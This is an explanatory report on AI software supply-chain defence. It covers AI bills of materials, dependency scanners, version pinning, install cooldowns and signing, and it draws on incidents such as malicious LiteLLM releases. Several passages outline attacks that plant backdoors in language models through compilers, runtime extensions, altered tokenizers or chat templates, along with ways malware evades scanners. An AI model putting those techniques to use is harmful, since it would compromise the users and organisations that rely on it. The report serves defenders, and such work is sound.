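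The large differences between the studies probably come from how they defined the correct answer. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each project and recorded every package pip brought in, including transitive dependencies. Wang and colleagues concentrated on dependencies that were evident from the repository, so correctly listing a transitive dependency could lower a tool's measured precision. The low precision in the larger study may also understate the tools' accuracy, because a repository can contain testing packages that an ordinary installation leaves out, and listing them is not a mistake.

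The recall figures overstate how much the tools detect because they leave out compiled libraries. The larger study checked each tool against a record of what pip installed, which contains only Python packages, so a tool could score 100% and still miss every compiled library inside the wheels. This gap matters more for AI projects than for most others, and both studies sampled Python projects of all kinds, not just AI ones.

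Lock files again seem to explain much of the difference between good and bad results. Bhuiyan and colleagues also tested 200 JavaScript repositories that all had lock files, and GitHub's export reached 88.2% precision and 86.7% recall. For Python, they looked at 9,575 cases in which GitHub's inventory lacked a version. In 62% of them, the developers had listed the package in requirements.txt without specifying a version.

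Python packages can also cause errors when their import names differ from their package names. A program that uses the package opencv-python imports it as cv2, so a tool that reads import statements must match cv2 to opencv-python.

Wang and colleagues also found that different tools' package lists for Python projects agreed only about 10% of the time in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 version of a tool agreed with its own 2024 version only 47% of the time on average. A company that compares inventories to find unexpected changes should therefore keep the scanner's version fixed, because an update to the scanner can look like a change in the software.

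### Components without a package record

Software composition analysis misses some components because they have no package name to look up. Suppose the developers of one inference engine, the software that serves a model's answers, copy a flawed file from another. An advisory for the original engine will not match the engine with the copied file, even though both run the same code. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) discusses research on this problem in Java, where tools that relied on package records missed copied and renamed components. Finding such copies requires comparing the code itself, which small edits can make harder.

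Container images, such as LiteLLM's Docker image, cause a similar problem because their developers can install packages that aren't listed in any manifest. A scan of the finished image can still find packages installed with pip, because pip records them, but software compiled or copied in by hand may leave no record. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites large surveys in which many popular images contained manually installed software that common SBOM tools missed. It also cites a test in which nine scanners reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same Java and JavaScript application.

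GPU libraries can enter a project as separate packages, inside another package's wheel or as part of the container image. A lock file lists only the separate packages. A company that wants a complete list has to scan the finished image and add whatever its build scripts copied in.

Code that comes with a downloaded model arrives even later, and it can change after the scan unless the developers have pinned the model's repository to an exact revision. Scanning this code in advance would at least show which packages it imports.

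Even a complete list of components does not show how they affect one another. In the torch.pi example, an inventory would correctly list both PyTorch and the dependency that changed its value for pi, but not the change itself. A scanner could search each package's source for code that reassigns another package's functions, but it would also flag harmless replacements and miss any in machine code. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of the two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which record static dependencies but do not check the running system.

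### The limits of known records

Matching packages against advisories cannot detect an attack before somebody discovers it. LiteLLM's malicious October release was on PyPI for 26 minutes before the first known report. A scan in that time could have listed the package with the right name, version and hash and still found no advisory, because none existed yet. Once the report was public, however, a company with a good inventory could quickly find which machines had installed the release and which keys it needed to replace.

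The scanner also needs protection, because it is third-party software that often runs in the same environment as a project's publishing keys. In March, attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, one of the tools in these studies. Pinning the scanner to a known version and hash, or running it without access to the publishing token, would have blocked that route.

A model's behaviour can be altered without any bad component for a scanner to report. In Chen and colleagues' attack, for example, genuine compilers activated the backdoor, so a scanner could correctly identify the compiler and its exact version and still have no reason to raise an alert.

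## What does a bill of materials for AI add?

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to the model, its data and how its developers trained it. It links a finished model to things that are no longer on the machine that runs it, such as the software that trained it. If one of them turns out to be compromised, a company can find the models it affected. But an AIBOM can be wrong or out of date, and even an accurate one doesn't show what the listed software does.

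### What the record contains

Suppose the shop with the chatbot stops renting a model. Its developers download an open language model and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, on 20,000 old customer conversations. An SBOM of the finished service would list PyTorch, Transformers and the other packages on the server. An AIBOM would add:

- **The model:** its name, its version and a hash of its weights file.
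- **The parent model:** the exact version of the open model that the developers started from.
- **The data:** where the conversations came from and how the developers cleaned them.
- **The training code and settings:** the scripts and packages that did the fine-tuning, and choices such as how quickly the weights changed.
- **The runtime and its settings:** the software that executes the model, and options such as the precision of its numbers.

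The most detailed official list of elements for an AI bill of materials comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which consists of the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies. The list has 50 elements in seven groups: the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

Some of these elements are too general to reveal tampering. For a tokenizer, the suggested entry is its type. But HiddenLayer's attack changed one entry in a tokenizer's vocabulary, which leaves the type the same, so the shop would also need a hash of the tokenizer file. The list allows such a hash but does not specifically include one, and it does not mention chat templates.

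It also has no separate element for the settings a model runs with. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose adding these settings, including the number of inputs processed together, the numerical precision and the kind of processor, along with a hash of the whole container. An investigator would need these details to reproduce an attack like the one by Chen and colleagues, which can depend on the exact compiler and processor.

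### One model in two formats

Most AIBOMs use one of two formats. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. SPDX gained its fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. The shop's model would look like this in each:

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | A component of type "machine-learning-model" | An AI package |
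| Parent model | An ancestor in the component's "pedigree" | A second AI package, joined by a "descendantOf" relationship |
| Customer conversations | A component of type "data", which the model card refers to | A dataset package, joined by a "trainedOn" relationship |
| Training settings | Properties in the model card, or a "formulation" section on how the model was made | A "hyperparameter" field and a text field about training |
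| Known limitations | The "considerations" part of the model card | A "limitation" field |
| PyTorch and other packages | Components in a dependency list | Packages, joined by "dependsOn" relationships |

A model card is a structured description of a model, its purpose and its limits. CycloneDX puts most of the information about a model in this card, while SPDX spreads it over several entries and names the relationships between them. A program can search either format for every model with a certain parent, provided that each bill of materials identifies the parent in the same way.

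Both formats also accept records that are almost empty. In CycloneDX the model card is optional, and a valid entry for the shop's model could consist of a type and a name. Rajbahadur and colleagues, who helped write the SPDX extension, report that its working group considered 103 possible fields. It chose 20 for models, five of them compulsory, and 18 for datasets, six of them compulsory. The group kept the compulsory fields few so that real projects could fill them in. But a file in either format can pass a format check and still leave out most of what an investigator needs.

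### Where generators get their information

Given the name of a model on Hugging Face, OWASP's AIBOM Generator reads the model's public repository, including the model card, licence, configuration files and links, and puts what it finds into a CycloneDX file. The file mostly repeats the publisher's own statements. The generator has no access to the machine where the shop runs the model, so it cannot list the runtime or extensions there.

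*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that works inside a company's development process and writes bills of materials in the SPDX 3.0 format. The tool takes settings and test results from MLflow, a program that logs training runs, and can also read GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face. If one source has no value for a field, it tries the next. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, a language model reads the code and documentation and writes an answer.

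The researchers tried AIGen on eight open-source projects and rated 124 fields, finding 59% free of errors and another 32% good apart from small omissions. The fields copied from logs were consistently correct, while the language model sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. The logs came from MLflow, which the researchers had themselves added to the projects, so a company without such logs should expect worse results. An invented entry is more harmful than an empty one, because a reader who sees an empty field knows to look elsewhere.

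### How complete are the records?

In July 2026, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, published the largest test so far. They collected the records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran OWASP's generator on each. The generator scores its own output out of 100 in five categories:

category score = points available × (fields present / fields expected)

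The model card is worth up to 30 points. The format's required fields, the metadata and the model's basic identification are worth up to 20 each, and links to outside material up to 10. The generator adds up the scores and deducts 5% or more if too many important fields are missing.

The average score was 54.3, which makes the records look about half complete. But the lowest score was 46.6, and that is exactly what a model gets if it has the worst result found in every category. Much of this minimum comes from fields that the generator can fill in for any model, such as the serial number of the record. An average model therefore scored only about eight points more than one with almost no documentation. The individual fields are more informative:

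| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Tokenizer type | 62% |
| Link to source code | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

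Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The zeros probably reflect the generator more than the models. Model cards often state a model's intended use, and it is hard to believe that none of almost 98,000 did. Several of the empty fields have names from SPDX, although the generator writes CycloneDX, so it may be checking for fields that it never fills. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the generator may affect which fields appear. The figures for datasets and licences are better evidence of what publishers leave out, because the generator can extract both.

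A high score does not mean that a model is safe. Many of the 269 top-scoring records described copies of well-known models in GGUF, the format in which Fogel and colleagues hid their altered chat templates. Someone who re-uploads a model with a malicious template can keep the original documentation and its score. The published field list also lacks the entries most useful for tracing tampering: a hash of the weights, the parent model and the runtime.

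### Signing the claims and linking them

Anyone can write a false AIBOM. TAIBOM, the framework by Safronov and colleagues, requires a signature on each part of the record, so that a reader can check who made a claim and whether anyone has changed it since. It also links the parts in the order in which developers build a system:

1. The training data and the training code, with its SBOM, produce a trained system.
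2. The trained system produces the weights.
3. The weights, a configuration and the code that runs the model make up the service that customers use.

Each entry includes a hash of the item it describes. If someone finds a serious flaw in a package that the shop used for fine-tuning, the shop can trace the links from that package to the weights and then to the chatbot. A plain list of the packages on the server would not show these links.

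Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX and CycloneDX cannot do the same. They are right that neither format requires authors to sign each claim, but they understate what SPDX 3.0 offers when they write that it treats datasets as generic files, since it has dataset fields and a relationship for training data. A company could therefore get part of TAIBOM's benefit by carefully filling in and signing an SPDX record.

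The paper compares features and reports no experiments with real attacks. Its claim that TAIBOM detects poisoned data needs qualification, because a hash shows only whether data has changed since somebody signed it. If an attacker added a poisoned conversation to the shop's collection before the signing, the hash would still match. The researchers warn that "trusted" does not mean secure. A change in memory, as in the torch.pi example, would also leave every signed file intact.

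### Complete, true and current

Three properties of an AIBOM are easy to confuse. The record is complete if it has an entry for everything it should cover, true if it matched the system when it was written, and current if it still matches the system.

Suppose the shop's developers create an AIBOM on Monday. It lists the weights, the parent model, the conversations, every package, the runtime and an extension that speeds up the runtime on the shop's graphics processors. All the hashes are correct. On Thursday, an engineer rebuilds the container to fix an unrelated bug, and the build script installs the newest version of the extension, which is malicious. The AIBOM was accurate on Monday and its signature is still valid, but the service is now running code that the AIBOM does not describe.

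US cybersecurity agency CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for a new SBOM with every build or update. It also explains that a signature confirms the source of a record and that nobody has altered it, but that the record's accuracy and completeness need separate checks.

If the shop followed this advice, Thursday's build would produce a new AIBOM with the extension's new version and hash. A developer who compared the two records would see that the extension had changed. The new record would be complete, accurate and up to date, but it would not show that the extension, like one of those in *(A)iSpy*, looks for a trigger in each input and changes the model's scores. Somebody would have to examine the extension or observe what it does to find that out.

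Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, found a similar limit for AI agents' tool servers. Their bill of materials records each tool's description, permitted inputs and safety checks. It could help detect four of six common developer mistakes, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no errors. The other two involved information passing from one tool to another or from an image to a tool, and detecting them required logs of the running system.

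*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) combines the record with monitoring to keep it current. One program records the original environment, a second detects packages that load or change during execution, and a third assesses whether a known flaw matters under those conditions. The system would detect the shop's unexpected extension if its version differed from the recorded one, but would still need another way to tell a malicious extension from a legitimate update.

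### What governments expect

Governments have published several documents on the subject since 2025, most of them advisory. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) released guidance on AI supply chains jointly with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated it on 5 March 2026. The guidance advises organisations to "require and maintain" both an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents, but lets them decide which measures to prioritise.

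CISA said in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 agencies, including CISA, set out a general plan in June 2025 and published the list of 50 elements on 12 May 2026. The list supplements an ordinary SBOM, and the agencies say it creates no legal requirements. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that following the list could still help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. France's agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

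CISA and 17 partner agencies then updated the general rules for SBOMs on 29 July 2026, replacing a US document from 2021. The new version applies to AI software but adds no fields for it and refers readers to the G7 list. Its most useful change for AI projects is that an SBOM should now include transitive dependencies, not just top-level ones as before. SBOM authors should also state whether they don't know a missing item or are deliberately withholding it.

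The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is law. It applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU, and manufacturers must include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Under the text adopted in 2024, this duty starts on 11 December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, but manufacturers do not have to publish it or include AI entries such as datasets. A separate reporting duty starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

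| Document | Date | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre, with the NSA and others | October 2025, updated 5 March 2026 | Advice | An AIBOM and an SBOM |
| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | 12 May 2026 | Voluntary | 50 elements for AI, on top of an SBOM |
| CISA and partners | 29 July 2026 | No new requirements | An SBOM for each release, including transitive dependencies |
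| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, SBOM from 11 December 2027 | Binding | An SBOM with at least top-level dependencies |

A manufacturer could therefore meet the EU's SBOM duty without recording a model's parent, its training data or the software that trained it.

### Useful record or paperwork?

The best argument for AIBOMs is that they help after an incident. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs can respond to a new vulnerability significantly faster because they can search their records for the affected component. CISA gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, and it also applies to AIBOMs, which cover cases that an SBOM misses.

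Suppose a company learns that a runtime extension it used last spring planted backdoors during training, as in the main attack in *(A)iSpy*. The company has since removed the extension, so a scan of its servers finds nothing, but the backdoor is still in the weights of every model the extension helped to train. If the company recorded the training software for each model, it can list those models in minutes. Otherwise it has to reconstruct the history from old logs or retrain every model from that period. The same search works for a compromised parent model, whose fine-tuned descendants may have different names and hashes.

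Critics object that companies will produce AIBOMs to satisfy customers and regulators and then never use them. The Hugging Face figures support this, since one field contains placeholder text 99.8% of the time. Even the benefits that Rajbahadur and colleagues report from a trial at a multinational company involve other documents. The AIBOM covered ethics and legal checklists and supplied parts of model cards.

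Accurate records can also create unproductive work. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities listed for a product's components cannot be exploited in that product. They give this as a leading reason customers do not ask for SBOMs. Zhou and colleagues found a similar share of false alarms, 92%, in their small sample. A longer inventory will produce more such alerts unless someone filters them.

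The objection is strongest against records that people write by hand or generate once from a public model card. It is weaker against the few entries that help in an incident, namely the hashes, the parent model and the exact software used to train and run the model. A build system can record most of these automatically, but they are useful only if the company can search them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself says that an AIBOM is not enough alone and must be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A company can test its own records by picking a package at random and timing how long it takes to name every model the package helped to train or run.

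## How can a malicious release be kept out before installation?

Developers can keep a malicious release out by pinning the versions they already use and waiting before they accept new ones. A one-day wait would have blocked most of the recorded attacks on AI packages, because somebody noticed them within hours. Scanners can also examine a release as soon as it appears, but they look mainly for theft. A release that only changed a model's answers could pass the scanners and still be on PyPI when the wait ended.

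### Pinning and hashes

A developer who asks pip for LiteLLM without naming a version gets the newest one. Pinning restricts pip to a single version, such as 1.106.2. If an attacker then publishes 1.107.0, the developer doesn't receive it until somebody changes the pin.

Pinning a dependency by version still relies on the package index to supply the same file every time. PyPI does not let a package change without a new version number, according to Debian's copy of pip's documentation. But a project can add files to an existing release, such as a wheel for another type of processor, and pip may install the new file instead of the one it installed before. An attacker with publishing rights could use this to reach people who have pinned an old version. PyPI now limits this risk by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison (2026) reports.

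Pinning by hash removes the remaining risk, because pip compares each download with a hash stored in the project's own files and stops if the two differ. If one package has a hash, pip requires one for every package, including transitive dependencies, because an attacker could otherwise get in through a package without one. Version 26.2 added a way to turn this rule off. PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, but it protects only against damaged downloads, since someone who could replace the file on the server could probably replace the hash too.

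Collecting hundreds of hashes by hand is tedious, so developers use a tool such as uv or pip-compile to write a lock file that includes them. PyPI warns that the popular command pip freeze does not produce such a file, because it records only versions.

A matching hash means the file is the same one the developer locked, which may already have been malicious. If someone had updated a lock file while LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI, the tool would have stored the malicious file's hash, and every later check would have passed. Pinning therefore concentrates the risk in updates, which developers can't put off forever because old versions accumulate known flaws.

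### Private mirrors

A company can make its machines install packages only from a private mirror, a package index that it runs and fills with copies from PyPI. If staff choose which releases to copy, each decision applies to every laptop and build machine, and to AI coding agents, which may add packages without anyone checking the version. ActiveState's *beyond dependency cooldowns* quotes a warning from the monitoring company Datadog that the library versions an agent uses are hard to track.

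Many mirrors copy a package the first time someone requests it. This provides no protection against a new malicious release, and the mirror may keep supplying its copy after PyPI has quarantined the original. For a mirror to protect against malicious releases, the installer also has to use only that mirror. In the torchtriton attack, pip could reach both PyTorch's own server and PyPI, and it installed the attacker's package from PyPI.

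### Waiting periods in pip and uv

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age. Willison (2026) tested this in April with a tool named LLM, whose version 0.31 had come out three days earlier. Pip installed version 0.30 when the minimum age was set to four days.

Both pip and uv, Astral's faster alternative, now support waiting periods, but users have to turn them on. Nesbitt's (2026) survey of installers in many programming languages, *package managers need to cool down*, lists the version numbers for this feature.

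| Feature | pip | uv |
|---|---|---|
| Hash checks | For every package, once one has a hash | Through the lock file |
| Lock file | Experimental support for the shared pylock.toml format | Its own format, uv.lock |
| Waiting period | A fixed date since version 26.0, a number of days since 26.1 | A fixed date, or a length of time since 0.9.17 |
| Different rules for some packages | Users can run a separate command without the wait | Settings for single packages or whole indexes |

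Poetry has had the feature since version 2.4.0. Conda, an installer for Python and other languages, still lacks it, but Mamba, a compatible replacement, added it in August 2026.

Lock files and waiting periods can conflict. A newly updated lock file may name a release that is only an hour old. Since version 26.2, pip applies the waiting period to pylock.toml files too, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), so it would refuse that release. In the same announcement, the pip maintainer Stéphane warned that the developers might still change or remove support for installing from these files.

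Astral documents gaps in uv's waiting period. It applies only to packages from an index, so uv can install a package directly from a Git repository without delay. In uv's pip-compatible mode, setting a new waiting period does not normally replace a package that is already installed. If a private mirror doesn't publish upload times, uv treats its files as unavailable until the user makes an exception. This is safe, but a developer whose installation suddenly fails may turn off the waiting period altogether.

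### Who would a delay have protected in October?

LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 103 minutes, so waiting any longer than that before installing new releases would have kept it out. With a one-day wait, pip would not have accepted the release until 11:40 UTC on 22 October, more than 22 hours after PyPI quarantined it. A seven-day wait would have given no more protection against this release.

| How the user obtained LiteLLM during the attack | No wait | One day | Seven days |
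|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version from PyPI | Infected | Protected | Protected |
| Older version, already pinned | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Newest version from PyPI, outside the project that sets the wait | Infected | Infected | Infected |
| Docker image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" | Infected | Infected | Infected |
| LiteLLM's separate registry for enterprise customers | Protected | Protected | Protected |

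The waiting period in pip or uv has no effect on ready-made Docker images. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four tags that pointed to infected images, including "main-stable", whose name suggests a safe choice. Tags like this can be moved to a different image, so users also need to pin images by hash.

A developer can also miss the protection by accident, because a wait set in one project's file does not apply to installations elsewhere on the same laptop, as Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. PyPI therefore recommends setting the wait for the whole machine. For users who had already installed the release, PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) advises deleting the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, then replacing every password and key that the machine could access.

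A one-day wait would also have stopped the malicious March releases of LiteLLM, the first malicious Ultralytics release and both bad versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework. It would have stopped a malicious release of telnyx too, which was on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes; telnyx was another package hit after the Trivy compromise in March. The fake torchtriton stayed up for about five days, so only the longer wait would have stopped it. Nesbitt cites a similar count by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten supply-chain attacks had windows of less than a week.

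These counts include only discovered attacks, and probably overrepresent those discovered quickly. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. The campaign that used the requests package as a key had been running for nearly ten weeks when The Hacker News reported it. A change to a model's answers could take even longer to notice.

### What if everybody waits?

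Paterson objects that people who wait are relying on others to install the release first and get hacked. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) adds that Woodruff's figures come from a time when most people did not wait, so they cannot be used to predict how quickly malware would be found if waiting became standard.

The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection, since people discovered it when the malware crashed users' machines. If all those users had waited a week, the crashes would have started a week later.

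The usual reply is that security companies scan releases immediately instead of waiting for victims. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) states that the company's automated tools blocked the March releases within seconds. If this is right, Sonatype's customers were protected more than an hour before anyone alerted PyPI, which suggests that fast scanning helps other users only if the scanning company shares the result. In October, a security researcher made the first known report.

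If everyone waited before installing new releases, security companies would still find ordinary malware. But users would take longer to discover problems by accident. These discoveries matter most for altered model behaviour, because a customer who notices strange answers may be the only person able to detect the attack.

ActiveState quotes Datadog's warning that "patient attackers may delay malware execution to survive the waiting period". A scanner that reads the code can still find a delayed payload if it is in the package. But the October malware fetched new instructions every hour, so the attacker's server could have sent nothing harmful for a week, and a scanner would have seen only the code that fetched instructions. That code was itself suspicious, so withholding harmful instructions works better against monitoring a package's behaviour than against reading its code.

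Paterson would rather have PyPI delay every new release for everyone. During the delay, scanners could examine the files, volunteers could test them, and PyPI could notify the maintainers. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version, and the Ruby package server gem.coop offers a 48-hour delay.

A queue seems better than relying on millions of separate waiting-period settings. It would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, and an unexpected notice might alert maintainers whose accounts have been hijacked. The LiteLLM team learned of its malicious release only after about 80 minutes. But the queue would need staff to handle urgent exceptions, and PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster reviews.

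### Urgent security fixes

A waiting period delays fixes as well as malicious releases. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing gateway, a seven-day wait gives them another week. PyPI recommends using a waiting period together with a vulnerability scanner so that urgent fixes aren't delayed.

Update tools such as Dependabot and Renovate, which propose new versions automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. For other updates, Dependabot waits three days by default. The security exception depends on a public advisory, so a fix released without one waits like any other release. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, automatically lifts the waiting period when the version in use has an advisory.

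Developers can also override the wait by hand. PyPI's example for pip sets the wait to zero for a whole command, so any new dependencies of the fixed package skip the wait too, and one of them could be malicious. In uv, developers can exempt only the fixed package, so its new dependencies still have to wait.

In the recorded attacks, most of the benefit of waiting to install a new release comes from the first day. A company could reasonably wait a short time for public-facing software and longer for packages that handle only its own data, where a late fix does less harm.

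### How scanners examine a release

The simplest scanners use static rules to search a package's files without running them. A rule might look for code that unpacks hidden text and executes it, or for a web address known from earlier malware. These scans are fast enough to run on every release, but attackers can evade them by disguising the code or splitting it up. In the latest wave of the requests campaign, the package mailreader contained a working mail parser and a malicious pickle file labelled as configuration. A second package, confext, contained the code that opened the file. A scanner that checked only mailreader found a harmless-looking request to read its settings.

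Comparing a release with the previous one can reveal a change that would look ordinary on its own, such as the startup file added in version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM. Comparing a release with its public source code can reveal files or settings that came from somewhere else, as Singh found with the October release. Neither comparison requires prior knowledge of the malware, but both work less well for machine code, because building the same source twice can produce different files. Comparison with the source also fails if the attacker has put the malicious code there.

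Other scanners, such as DySec, install or import the package in a sandbox, an isolated machine, and record which files it opens and which connections it makes. Running disguised code exposes what it does, but the code may not run during the test, as the requests campaign showed.

A language model can read a release's code and judge whether it fits the package's stated purpose. Claude did this successfully for the March LiteLLM release, after a crash had made a developer suspicious. Reviewing every new release is harder, because nearly all are harmless and nobody has pointed to a suspicious file.

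### How accurate are the scanners?

Because so few packages are malicious, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and in 2025 it handled between five and six malware reports a day. A scanner that caught every malicious project and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones would raise seven or eight false alarms a day, more than half of its alerts. Scanning new versions of existing projects would add many more false alarms.

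Test results are mixed. PyPI removed only four of the 11 packages that DySec newly flagged in 2025, so as many as seven may have been false alarms. Scanners did badly in the 2026 tests on the *(A)iSpy* extension and on altered chat templates, but those tests involved attacks on model behaviour and do not measure how well scanners find ordinary credential theft. Sonatype detected a credential stealer quickly, but the attackers had made little effort to hide it.

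PyPI reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm by giving more weight to reports from trusted researchers. When reports carry enough weight, they trigger an automatic quarantine, which stopped the malicious telnyx release. That quarantine still came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, longer than the 1 hour and 12 minutes for LiteLLM that month.

### What would reveal an attack on model behaviour?

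Scanners check for signs of theft because nearly all the malware they have to catch steals something. Gao and colleagues argue that this focus has created a false sense of security about AI packages. A scanner treats the line that changes PyTorch's value for pi as an ordinary assignment.

One proposal is to check the source of every direct and transitive dependency for code that changes another package's variables or accesses the internal state of the function that called it. Someone who understands both security and machine learning would then decide whether each change could affect the model. This review needs both kinds of expertise because a change such as switching image-scaling methods looks harmless to an ordinary security reviewer.

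Gao and colleagues base the proposal on their statement that packages rarely change each other's code, but they give no count. Some AI packages replace functions in Transformers to make it faster, so they would trigger an alarm every time. A scanner could reduce these false alarms by reporting only replacements that a new release adds. It would still miss compiled code, and Gao and colleagues accept that someone would have to run the package to check disguised code.

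That test would have to include the software the attacker wants to change. In the example with pi, the malicious dependency does nothing if PyTorch is missing, so a test in a bare sandbox would find nothing wrong. A better sandbox would load PyTorch, Transformers and a small model, import the new release and check whether any of their functions had changed. This would expose a function replaced at import, but a package that acts only on a particular model or on its thousandth call would still pass.

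### What AI developers discuss

Gao and colleagues also studied how much attention AI developers pay to these risks. They collected 549,635 issues (bug reports and questions) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub, as of 31 October 2024. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out any that might concern a safeguard against supply-chain attacks, instructing it to include doubtful cases, and then used GPT-4 to identify which safeguards each one discussed.

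| Project | Issues and pull requests | Share that concerned a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 28,867 | 3.06% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1.83% |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1.40% |
| Keras | 18,293 | 0.87% |

The highest share was 14%, in a Microsoft course for beginners with only 279 items. The spread was similar among 302,033 items from 50 popular Linux projects, so AI developers are not unusually careless. Gao and colleagues think AI developers should be more careful than others, because their software can also fail in ways that ordinary security checks miss.

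To test the method, two researchers read 200 pull requests, 50 of which they both labelled. They agreed closely, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect agreement. Measured against their labels, the language models found 97.8% of the relevant items (recall), but about one in five of the items they flagged was irrelevant (78.9% precision). Correcting for the missed and wrongly flagged items would lower PyTorch's share from 1.40% to about 1.1%.

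The recall figure is harder to interpret because 97.8% requires at least 45 relevant cases, and a random sample of 200 items from the full collection should contain only a handful. The researchers may have drawn the sample from items that GPT-3.5 had already selected, or counted each safeguard separately. If they used preselected items, the figure does not show how many discussions GPT-3.5 missed.

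Pinning was the most widely discussed safeguard, with at least ten relevant items in 21 of the 50 projects. Six projects had at least ten items on isolating untrusted code, and two had that many on a process for vetting dependencies. Maintainers usually accepted such proposals, merging 84% of the closed ones in Transformers and 64% in PyTorch. The paper gives no merge rates for ordinary proposals, so PyTorch's lower rate may have nothing to do with security.

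Gao and colleagues read discussions of pinning and found that most developers pinned versions to get reproducible results rather than to stop an attack. The pin blocks a new malicious release either way, but a developer who only wants reproducibility has less reason to store hashes or to wait a day before moving the pin to the newest version.

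## What do signatures and model-file scans prove?

A valid signature proves that a particular person or system signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove the file is harmless. In October 2026, for example, the LiteLLM project's own release process signed malware. Scanners for model files look for dangerous code, but many classify a function by its name, and that name can refer to different code on the machine that loads the model.

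### Hashes, signatures and logs

A matching hash proves that a download is the same file somebody hashed earlier, but not who made it.

A digital signature links a file to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to sign the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed that exact file, but not whether that person was the maintainer or someone who stole the key.

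Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need to store a private key for years. An automated build uses it as follows:

1. The build obtains a short-lived token from a service such as GitHub, which confirms which project and workflow (automated script) is running.
2. The build creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow.
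3. The build signs the file's hash and discards the private key.
4. A public transparency log records the signature.

Developers call this keyless signing, although the build briefly uses a key. A user checks that the signature is valid and that the certificate names the expected workflow.

The log is designed so that its operator cannot change or delete an entry unnoticed. This helps investigators, because an attacker who breaks into a project cannot remove the evidence from the log. LiteLLM's October attacker tried to remove the records of the release run. Maintainers can also use the log to spot signatures they did not expect, but only if someone monitors it.

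### What a provenance attestation adds

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file. Its value depends on how easily someone could make the build system sign a false statement. SLSA, a security framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, ranks build systems on this:

| SLSA build level | Requirement | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
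| 1 | The build produces a provenance record | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Makes it much harder to forge the record or tamper with another build |

Even level 3 does not require the source code to be safe. If someone with the right permissions starts a build of malicious code, the service will complete it and accurately record the result. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code, and the highest requires a second person to review changes. This would do little to stop an attacker who already controlled several engineers' accounts.

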